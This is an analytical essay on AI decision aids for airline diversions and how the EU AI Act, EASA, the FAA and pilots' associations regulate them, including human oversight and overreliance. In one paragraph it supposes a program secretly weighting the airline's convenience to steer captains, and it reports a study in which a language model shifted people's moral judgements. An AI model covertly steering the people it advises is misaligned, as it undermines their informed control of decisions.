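Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked four larger models about the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves five. GPT-4o endorsed diverting it in 14% of its answers to a short question beginning "Should I", but in 99% when asked whether this was morally permissible. Nine days earlier, it had endorsed diverting the trolley in 30% of its answers to the original wording. o3-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, endorsed pushing someone off a bridge to stop the trolley in 2% of its answers to the short question and 71% when the question described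 the scene. A single answer from a single model, as in the pilot study, is therefore poor evidence of that model's values.

Framing also affects larger models. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested how six models chose between a safe and a risky option in emergencies such as an outbreak or a wildfire. Without further information, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the wording stressed losses. When they could read four cards of details first, the gap fell from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 but rose from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini. The details mostly counted against the risky option, which may account for part of the change. The paper also cites a 2026 comparison of 20 models in which conversational models were sensitive to framing and reasoning models were not.

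Stronger models may be better than people at finding a third option. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), compromises proposed by GPT-5 scored 95.5 for combining the competing values, while those proposed by people scored 73.8. This matters in aviation because a real rescue crew could ask whether another aircraft was nearby, which the questionnaire did not allow.

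*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the flying skill of 12 models on 73 emergency tasks in two light aircraft. The models had no access to the checklists. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, completed 72.6% of its attempts without breaking a safety rule, and succeeded in all three attempts on 53% of the tasks. It broke a safety rule in fewer than 3% of attempts, so most of its failures were incomplete procedures. None of the tasks involved a moral conflict, so a high score doesn't show that a model would weigh a patient's life well.

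### The case for leaving moral judgement to pilots

Captains can see how frightened or ill a passenger is and can ask the doctor how sure the diagnosis is. Moor wrote in 2009 that computers' lack of common sense was probably the most serious objection to ethical machines. Language models have since weakened that objection, but they still have only the information that reaches them. Moor also argues that people may reasonably keep a decision for themselves even when a machine could make it competently. On an airliner, the justification for this is the passengers' interest in having a person on board who shares the danger and must answer for the choice. The captain's wish to decide cannot justify it, because the lives at stake are mostly other people's.

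Scale is another reason, because a badly chosen weight in the recommendation system affects the whole fleet, while a captain with strange priorities endangers one flight at a time. Himmelreich has a similar worry about models that give the same utilitarian answer to everyone inclined to defer to them.

Pilots' moral judgement also has faults. In the study by De Morais and colleagues, all the pilots gambled when the certain outcome was described as deaths, but 43% did when it was described as rescues, a gap of 57 points compared with 18 for lay people. Some of Zhang's pilots reported that many colleagues were biased against diverting to Africa, and thought this unjustified when someone had a heart attack and Casablanca was the nearest airport. One said that crews with little time have to rely on gut feeling, which often leads to poor decisions. A tired captain near the end of a night flight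 is even less able to compare options, and one who fears the chief pilot may give the company's costs more weight than any airline would put in writing. Moor thinks machines might sometimes be fairer than biased or incompetent people, for example when distributing aid after a disaster.

These faults are good reasons to help pilots but weaker reasons to replace their judgement. People choose a program's weights too, and at an airline they may work for the same managers who put pressure on the captain. But they can choose the weights before any emergency, debate them and let outsiders inspect them. A program can also correct particular biases without making the decision, for example by showing both survivors and deaths for each option, or by alerting the crew that they have not considered the nearest airport.

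Even captains who make every decision themselves may gradually adopt a program's values. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with a language model whose arguments were based either on strict rules or on the best overall outcome. People's judgements moved towards the model's principles, and most of the change remained two weeks later. A ranked list of airports contains no arguments, so it may have less influence, but a captain could see such lists for 20 years. Airlines could check for this effect in training by asking captains to choose an airport without the program and comparing their choices with those from earlier years. If captains began to accept longer flights for sick passengers, the airline would need to find out whether they had learned something about medicine or had only become used to the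 program's weights.

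## Rules and ethical assessments for AI in the cockpit

An airline that checked its captains in this way would do so voluntarily. In late 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has binding aviation rules written specifically for AI. The EU has a general AI law that sets out what aviation authorities are to consider when they write such rules, and EASA has published guidance and a first proposal. The FAA has a roadmap, and the pilots' associations have published a list of demands.

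### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many safety components of products. Aircraft already have their own certification system, so the Act mostly does not regulate them directly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, 2018/1139, so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

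A company that sells high-risk recruitment software will have to meet these requirements as written, but the maker of a diversion program will have to meet whatever version of them appears in aviation law. The phrase "take into account" gives the authorities some freedom in writing that version.

As adopted in 2024, Article 108 applied to rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. A diversion program built into an airliner's certified equipment falls under airworthiness, but one on the captain's tablet normally falls under the rules for airline operations, which Article 108 did not cover. EASA's first proposal is meant to serve the fields in Article 108 and allow the same standards to be extended to others later. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking already list the regulations on aircrew and aerodromes among those the agency intends to amend.

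Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it. *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a presentation by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, quotes this clause. It applies particularly to systems that give recommendations, such as a diversion program.

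Awareness is a modest requirement. In the simulator trials of the 1990s, nearly all the pilots acted on a false fire message despite a reminder before the flight. A manufacturer that met this clause by adding a paragraph to the manual would probably change very little. It would do more by designing the display so that pilots notice when they should check the advice, and the article's broader requirement for effective oversight arguably makes such a design necessary.

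The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postpones the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. For systems covered by the product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives the new date as 2 August 2028, a year later than before. That date matters less for aircraft, because most of the requirements apply to them only through aviation rules that nobody has adopted yet.

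The Omnibus amends both the basic aviation regulation and the AI Act. According to a European Parliament summary, it also narrows the definition of a safety component to AI systems that are likely to have a negative impact. A supplier might use the narrower definition to argue that a program that only gives advice is not a safety component, because the advice can cause harm only if a pilot follows it. The experiments on automation bias are a good reason to reject that argument.

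### EASA's ethics-based assessment

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks any company seeking approval for a machine-learning system to carry out an "ethics-based assessment". The assessment has seven headings, which EASA calls gears. They come from an expert group that advised the European Commission in 2019. The group turned the headings into a list of questions a year later, and EASA adapted the questions to aviation. The first of the eight objectives, ET-01, is to carry out the assessment, and the other seven fall under four of the headings.

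| Heading | Objectives | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | ET-02 | No risk of overreliance, attachment, addictive behaviour or manipulation |
| Technical robustness and safety | None of its own | EASA relies on its technical objectives |
| Privacy and data governance | ET-03 | Compliance with data protection law |
| Transparency | None of its own | EASA relies on its other objectives, including those on explainability |
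| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | ET-04 | No unfair bias that could harm performance or safety |
| Societal and environmental well-being | ET-05 to ET-08 | Telling users that they are dealing with AI, an environmental analysis, training in new skills, and protection of old ones |
| Accountability | None of its own | EASA covers audits and risk management, and leaves other parts to other authorities |

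ET-04 covers only unfair bias that could harm performance or safety. For example, a voice-operated adviser that often misunderstood pilots with a particular accent would fail because the misunderstandings could be dangerous. This narrow scope is defensible for a safety agency, but a system could pass and still be unfair, so an airline should not treat a pass as proof of fairness.

Objective ET-05 requires that end users be told that they are interacting with an AI system and whether it records personal data about them. For a route-planning program in the operations centre, the end user is the dispatcher. The captain who receives the finished flight plan does not interact with the program, so ET-05 gives the captain no clear right to know that a program proposed the route.

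ET-06 requires an analysis of harm to the environment and human health over the system's whole life. The analysis should cover whether the system uses more energy than a conventional one, makes aircraft burn more fuel, or could increase traffic by making flying easier or cheaper. It should also cover effects on people's "physical, mental and moral integrity". This last item is unusual in a technical approval, and EASA does not explain how a company might assess it. One plausible case is a captain who followed a program's advice, had a passenger die, and could never find out why the program gave that advice.

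The two objectives on skills are more practical. For ET-07, the company compares the pilots' present work with what the new system will require, and arranges training and supervised practice to fill the gaps. For ET-08, it assesses which skills the pilots may lose, gives them ways to practise in a controlled environment, and tests them at the end of the programme. EASA expects more of this for Level 2B systems than for Level 2A. A diversion adviser is only Level 1B, but it could still weaken a skill, since a crew that always starts from a ranked list gets little practice at drawing one up. An airline could meet ET-08 by having each crew handle a few simulator diversions a year with the adviser switched off.

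EASA's 2024 paper gives the least guidance on accountability, the subject most relevant to blame. EASA cannot decide who compensates an injured passenger or whether a prosecutor should charge a captain, because those decisions belong to courts and parliaments. It could ask applicants to write down who will explain a bad recommendation to the people it harmed, but the paper sets no such objective.

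### The demand for "no risk" of overreliance

ET-02, the strictest requirement in the assessment, obliges the company to ensure that its system "bears no risk of creating overreliance". EASA adds that it considers systems with even the potential to create overreliance unacceptable in aviation. The agency accepts reliance on a system only while the user is still able to oversee it.

Taken literally, a requirement that AI create no risk of over-reliance would rule out every useful adviser. People tend to check a source less as it proves right more often, so a good record is enough to create the risk. A company could remove that risk only by making its program too unreliable for anyone to trust. Autopilots would also fail the requirement, as would a respected captain whose first officer has stopped questioning him.

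No experiment could rule out risk entirely. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a diversion aid recommended an airport that was filling up. If a manufacturer repeated the test with 32 pilots and none overrelied on the aid, the true rate of overreliance could still be as high as 9%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 pilots with no failures, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. Each test would cover only one kind of bad advice.

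No adviser can meet EASA's objective as written, but the test EASA proposes for it is much easier to pass. The company has to verify that the people using the system "can perform oversight". Zhang's pilots could oversee their aid, but most of those who received only recommendations did not, so even a bad aid like that one might well pass.

Aviation normally sets a tolerable rate for each kind of failure and asks for evidence that the rate is met. ET-02 instead bans overreliance absolutely. Everybody has to ignore such a ban, so it gives honest companies no target and leaves a regulator free to refuse any product it dislikes. A defender of ET-02 could reply that safety rules often set an ideal and leave engineers to get as close as they can. This has some merit, since a rule that accepted "a little" overreliance might invite companies to do nothing about it.

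An absolute ban could also lead to deaths. Suppose that crews without a program choose a seriously worse airport in 5% of diversions. A program makes a bad recommendation in 2% of diversions, and crews miss 60% of these, so they follow bad advice in 1.2% of diversions. In about another 1%, they reject good advice and choose a worse airport. Crews with the program therefore make a serious mistake in about 2.2% of diversions, less than half the rate of crews without it, even though they overrely on the program most times it is wrong.

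A workable standard would require manufacturers to run tests in which some of the AI's recommendations are deliberately wrong. The manufacturer would compare crews who saw the recommendations with crews who had the same information without them. It would have to show that crews with the recommendations made fewer serious mistakes overall, and that the rare mistakes that could destroy the aircraft stayed within a separate limit.

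### What the November 2025 proposal changed

EASA seems to have recognised part of the problem. Its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, turns the guidance for Levels 1 and 2 into draft specifications. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the agency has moved overreliance from the ethics objectives to those on human factors, and the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI to those on explainability. The wording in Waller's presentation on ethics still bans any risk of attachment, addictive behaviour or manipulation, but only for Level 2 systems.

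Moving overreliance to human factors is an improvement. Specialists in that field already run simulator trials and measure errors, whereas an ethics assessment can easily become a form that somebody fills in at the end. The new limit on manipulation is harder to defend. If a Level 1B program secretly gave the airline's convenience a large weight in its safety score, it would steer captains without their knowledge. They would have less chance to object than a captain who watches a Level 2 system start a turn.

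Two other changes concern the ethics of the whole system. Waller's slides omit the earlier words about performance and safety from the duty to avoid unfair bias, which would make the duty broader. A new objective for Level 2 forbids "socially unacceptable characteristics" in the system or in its intended use. This objective could cover whose interests a system serves, but it would not apply to a ranking of airports at Level 1B, and people disagree about what is socially acceptable.

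The proposal also restricts the technology. EASA told Halldale that it would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be. Safety-related systems could not keep learning in service, so every approved model would be frozen, like the one in the valley landing. Manufacturers would retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change. Companies would also have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records.

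None of this is in force, and Ryan reported in September 2026 that EASA had still not responded to the public comments. The planned second proposal will connect the general standards to the existing rules for particular fields, such as airworthiness or crew training. EASA first intended to publish it in 2026, according to the drone news site Unmanned Airspace. Until that link exists, an airline could comply with every current operating rule without consulting the new standards. The wait may not delay the most advanced systems much, because EASA expects no approvals above Level 1 before 2035, as Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the pilot school FTE Jerez, told Halldale.

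### What the June 2026 draft adds

The third issue of the concept paper is guidance, like the earlier issues, and is still a draft. EASA released it on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3 and also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit statements of knowledge. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

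*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial commentary on the opening chapters, explains two new forms of oversight for flights that nobody is watching continuously. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate system imitates an attentive human supervisor. EASA intends both to satisfy the AI Act's article on human oversight.

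Remote oversight works for failures that the system can detect. The program in the valley landing could not detect that its rating was wrong, so it would have raised no alert, and a supervisor on the ground would have learned of the turbulence only after the crash. Delegated oversight could do better if the second system used different data, such as reports from other aircraft. But Article 14 requires oversight by people, and a program that monitors another program meets that requirement only if we count the engineers who designed it. They would be overseeing flights they never observe, through decisions they made years earlier. That can be a real form of control, as the philosophers of meaningful human control argue, but only if those engineers know what they are responsible for.

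The draft also introduces a "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally been based on what happens when a system fails, without counting the accidents it prevents. Under the draft, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer could qualify for checks one level less strict. This reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic kinds of failure, and a board at EASA would judge each case.

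This is fairer to useful advisers than the "no risk" rule, and it fits the calculation above, in which a program that crews sometimes trusted too much still halved their mistakes. But a manufacturer that optimistically assumed pilots would notice bad advice would rate a failure as less serious, as Boeing did with MCAS, and would also overstate the benefit. The board should therefore accept only benefits measured with real crews.

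### The FAA's roadmap

Like EASA's concept papers, the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan and not a regulation. The FAA wants to work within its existing safety requirements and introduce AI gradually, starting where the risk is low. It also wants to distinguish systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. The roadmap has no equivalent of EASA's ethics-based assessment.

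The FAA's most distinctive principle on responsibility is its warning against personifying AI. It wants people to treat AI as a tool and to keep responsibility with the humans who design and use it. EASA, by contrast, describes Level 2 as "human-AI teaming" and Level 2B as collaboration towards a shared goal. A pilot who thinks of a program as a teammate may expect it to notice what a first officer would, such as 40 other aircraft heading for the same airport. A manufacturer that calls the program a teammate may also find it easier to blame the program rather than itself for a mistake.

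The FAA is right that a program cannot share the blame, but the word "tool" can also mislead people. A diversion program influences the judgement of the pilot who is supposed to control it, whereas a torque wrench does not affect which bolt the mechanic chooses to tighten. EASA's terms at least draw attention to this influence, because they make designers ask who is doing what at each moment. Keeping responsibility with people also leaves open which people are responsible. If a wrench breaks, we ask whether the maker built it badly or the mechanic misused it. In the valley landing, the maker's data and the crew's choice both contributed, and calling the program a tool does not help to separate them.

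### What the pilots' associations demand

The European and international pilots' associations published their joint position in December 2025. It is the shortest of these documents and the easiest to test a product against. The associations say an AI system should present options to a pilot, "never a fixed outcome", and show how it selected them and how confident it is in them. The pilot chooses which option to follow, if any, and starts any action. Pilots must also be able to override any automation that acts on an AI system's output.

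ECA and IFALPA base their positions on liability as much as on safety. They fear that unclear liability would distort pilots' decisions, so they want AI to have no more authority or liability than any ordinary aircraft system. They also want regulators to define who is responsible when AI influences a decision.

The first demand, "options only", needs a clearer definition because it could allow the options to be ranked. A ranked list of three airports pushes the captain towards the first name in a way that an alphabetical list does not. Zhang's aid recommended up to three airports, let the pilots pick any of them or none, and still produced the error at Hanover. Allowing a ranking would therefore leave little protection against overreliance, but forbidding it would remove the feature that makers of such programs most want to sell. The associations could reasonably ask that the ranking stay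 hidden until the pilot has named a preference.

The associations' demand that pilots can always override AI is sound for choosing between airports, where there is usually time, but it would create problems in other situations. An AI version of the automatic pull-up that saved an unconscious F-16 pilot would have to act without a pilot starting it, which the associations' wording forbids. They may accept this, since they doubt that AI is mature enough to hold any authority. The European association told Halldale that rules should not even appear to give AI limited operational authority where safety is critical. This conflicts directly with EASA's proposal, which covers Level 2B, where a system holds some of that authority.

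The associations accept that pilots should challenge an AI system's outputs where necessary. This duty deserves more detail than they give it. An association that wants its members to have the final word could describe what a careful pilot does before making the final decision.

### EASA's survey of aviation professionals

EASA also asked people in the industry what they would accept. The survey by Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, presented 231 professionals with eight imaginary cases:

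- monitoring pilots' physiological data;
- helping pilots with go-arounds, in which they abandon a landing and climb away;
- maintaining aircraft structures;
- allocating airlines to airport terminals;
- assigning crew members to flights;
- recognising speech in voice communications;
- the risk of losing skills;
- working in a team with an AI system, including the new competencies this needs and who is responsible.

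Respondents rated how comfortable they felt with each case, how much they trusted the system, and whether they could accept it. The overall score was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint of 4. Berlenga interprets the results to mean that respondents had no clear opinion in any of the eight cases, on any of the three measures.

Two thirds of the respondents rejected at least one of the eight cases, which could reflect either mild or strong opposition. If 13% of people rejected each case, and rejecting one made them no more likely to reject another, about 67% would reject at least one. If the same people tended to reject every case, the share rejecting each one would be much higher.

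Respondents agreed far more about regulation. In the six cases for which Waller reports figures, support for it ranged from 80.5% for allocating terminals to 98.3% for teaming with AI. Between 52% and 77% wanted EASA to do the oversight. Respondents also wanted a very clear line between human and AI accountability, especially in shared tasks. The FAA would object to assigning accountability to the AI system, because a program cannot be accountable for anything. It would be more useful to distinguish the pilot's accountability from that of the people responsible for the program.

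The survey collected 2,395 reasons for not accepting AI. About 30% concerned the systems themselves, such as their performance, 28% concerned harm to the people using them, 11% the use of personal data, and only 6% aviation safety. Professionals may be more worried about safety than the last figure suggests, since a complaint about poor performance may well reflect a worry about safety.

The sample limits the conclusions. About 80% of the respondents were men, 62% were between 40 and 59, and most had over ten years' experience. About a fifth worked for national aviation authorities. About 76% worked directly with AI systems, so people who avoid or rarely meet AI were probably underrepresented. Few people in such a heavily regulated industry would say a new technology needs no rules. None of the cases was a diversion adviser. Go-around support is only a rough substitute, because a pilot close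 to the runway has seconds to respond.

Comfort and acceptance are also imperfect measures of ethics, because a captain may be comfortable with a program that endangers a passenger or dislike one that would save lives. The survey is better evidence of which explanations and safeguards professionals will ask for than of which systems are right to use.

Passengers were not among the respondents. EASA has planned a second survey for the general public, and Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* lists that survey's five scenarios as drone landings, air traffic planning, predictive maintenance, automatic taxiing and airport planning. EASA will apparently not ask the public about AI advice to pilots, although passengers have more at stake in a diversion than in the choice of a gate. EASA does not intend to use the answers to decide whether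 to approve a system.

### One faulty recommendation under each framework

The table applies each framework to the valley landing, in which the program underestimated the danger of an unusual wind. It treats each framework as if it were fully in force. The column for the AI Act assumes that aviation law adopts the Act's requirements unchanged.

| | EU AI Act | EASA's guidance and proposal | FAA roadmap | ECA and IFALPA |
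|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prevent the error? | The manufacturer, through risk management and checks on its data | The company seeking approval, through data checks, tests and monitoring in service | The manufacturer, within existing safety rules | The manufacturer and the regulator, to the standard of any other aircraft system |
| Who must inform the pilot? | The manufacturer, in the instructions and the design | The company seeking approval, through explanations, warnings and training | The manufacturer, under the usual rules for flight decks | The manufacturer, by showing how the program chose its options and how confident it is |
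| Who decides? | The pilot, who must be able to disregard the advice | The pilot | The pilot | The pilot |
| Who answers afterwards? | Other laws decide | Partly a matter for other authorities | People, never the program | The pilot, in proportion to control and understanding, with the rest for regulators to define |

The frameworks agree that the manufacturer should prevent the error and the pilot should decide. They differ mostly in how much the pilot must know before deciding, and all of them are vague about the last question.

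Article 108 of the AI Act refers only to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems themselves. Another part of the Act sets duties for organisations that use these systems, such as assigning oversight to competent people and monitoring how the systems perform, but Article 108 does not extend those duties to airlines. If three crews had reported rough landings in the valley, the airline's duty to act on the reports would have to come from aviation's existing rules on safety management.

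EASA comes closest to covering the system's whole life because it requires monitoring after approval. But it doesn't require anyone to give an ethical justification for the weights behind a Level 1B ranking. An explanation can show that the program preferred the valley because it was 12 minutes closer, without showing who decided that 12 minutes were worth the extra risk.

The FAA holds people rather than AI responsible, but does not specify how responsibility is divided among them. In practice, this favours people who are hard to identify, such as the engineer who selected the training data and is one of hundreds of employees, over the captain, whose name is on the flight plan.

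The pilots' associations' position would make the captain of the valley flight accountable to the extent that he or she had control and understanding. The captain had full control over the choice of airport but almost no understanding of the turbulence estimate. The position does not specify how much accountability remains when a pilot has one without the other, as is likely in most disputes about AI advice.

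No framework makes anyone responsible for telling injured passengers that an AI system was involved. None clearly covers a captain who receives advice from an AI system through a dispatcher without knowing its source.

EASA's second proposal could fill several of these gaps with little extra work. EASA wants authorities to ask who remains responsible for a decision when advanced automation is involved, and it would be worth asking the same about a Level 1B adviser. Before approval, the manufacturer and the airline could sign a short statement naming who keeps the data current, who sets the weights, who tells crews about known limits, and who will explain a bad recommendation to the people it harmed. The regulator could refuse approval if the statement didn't name someone for each of these four duties.
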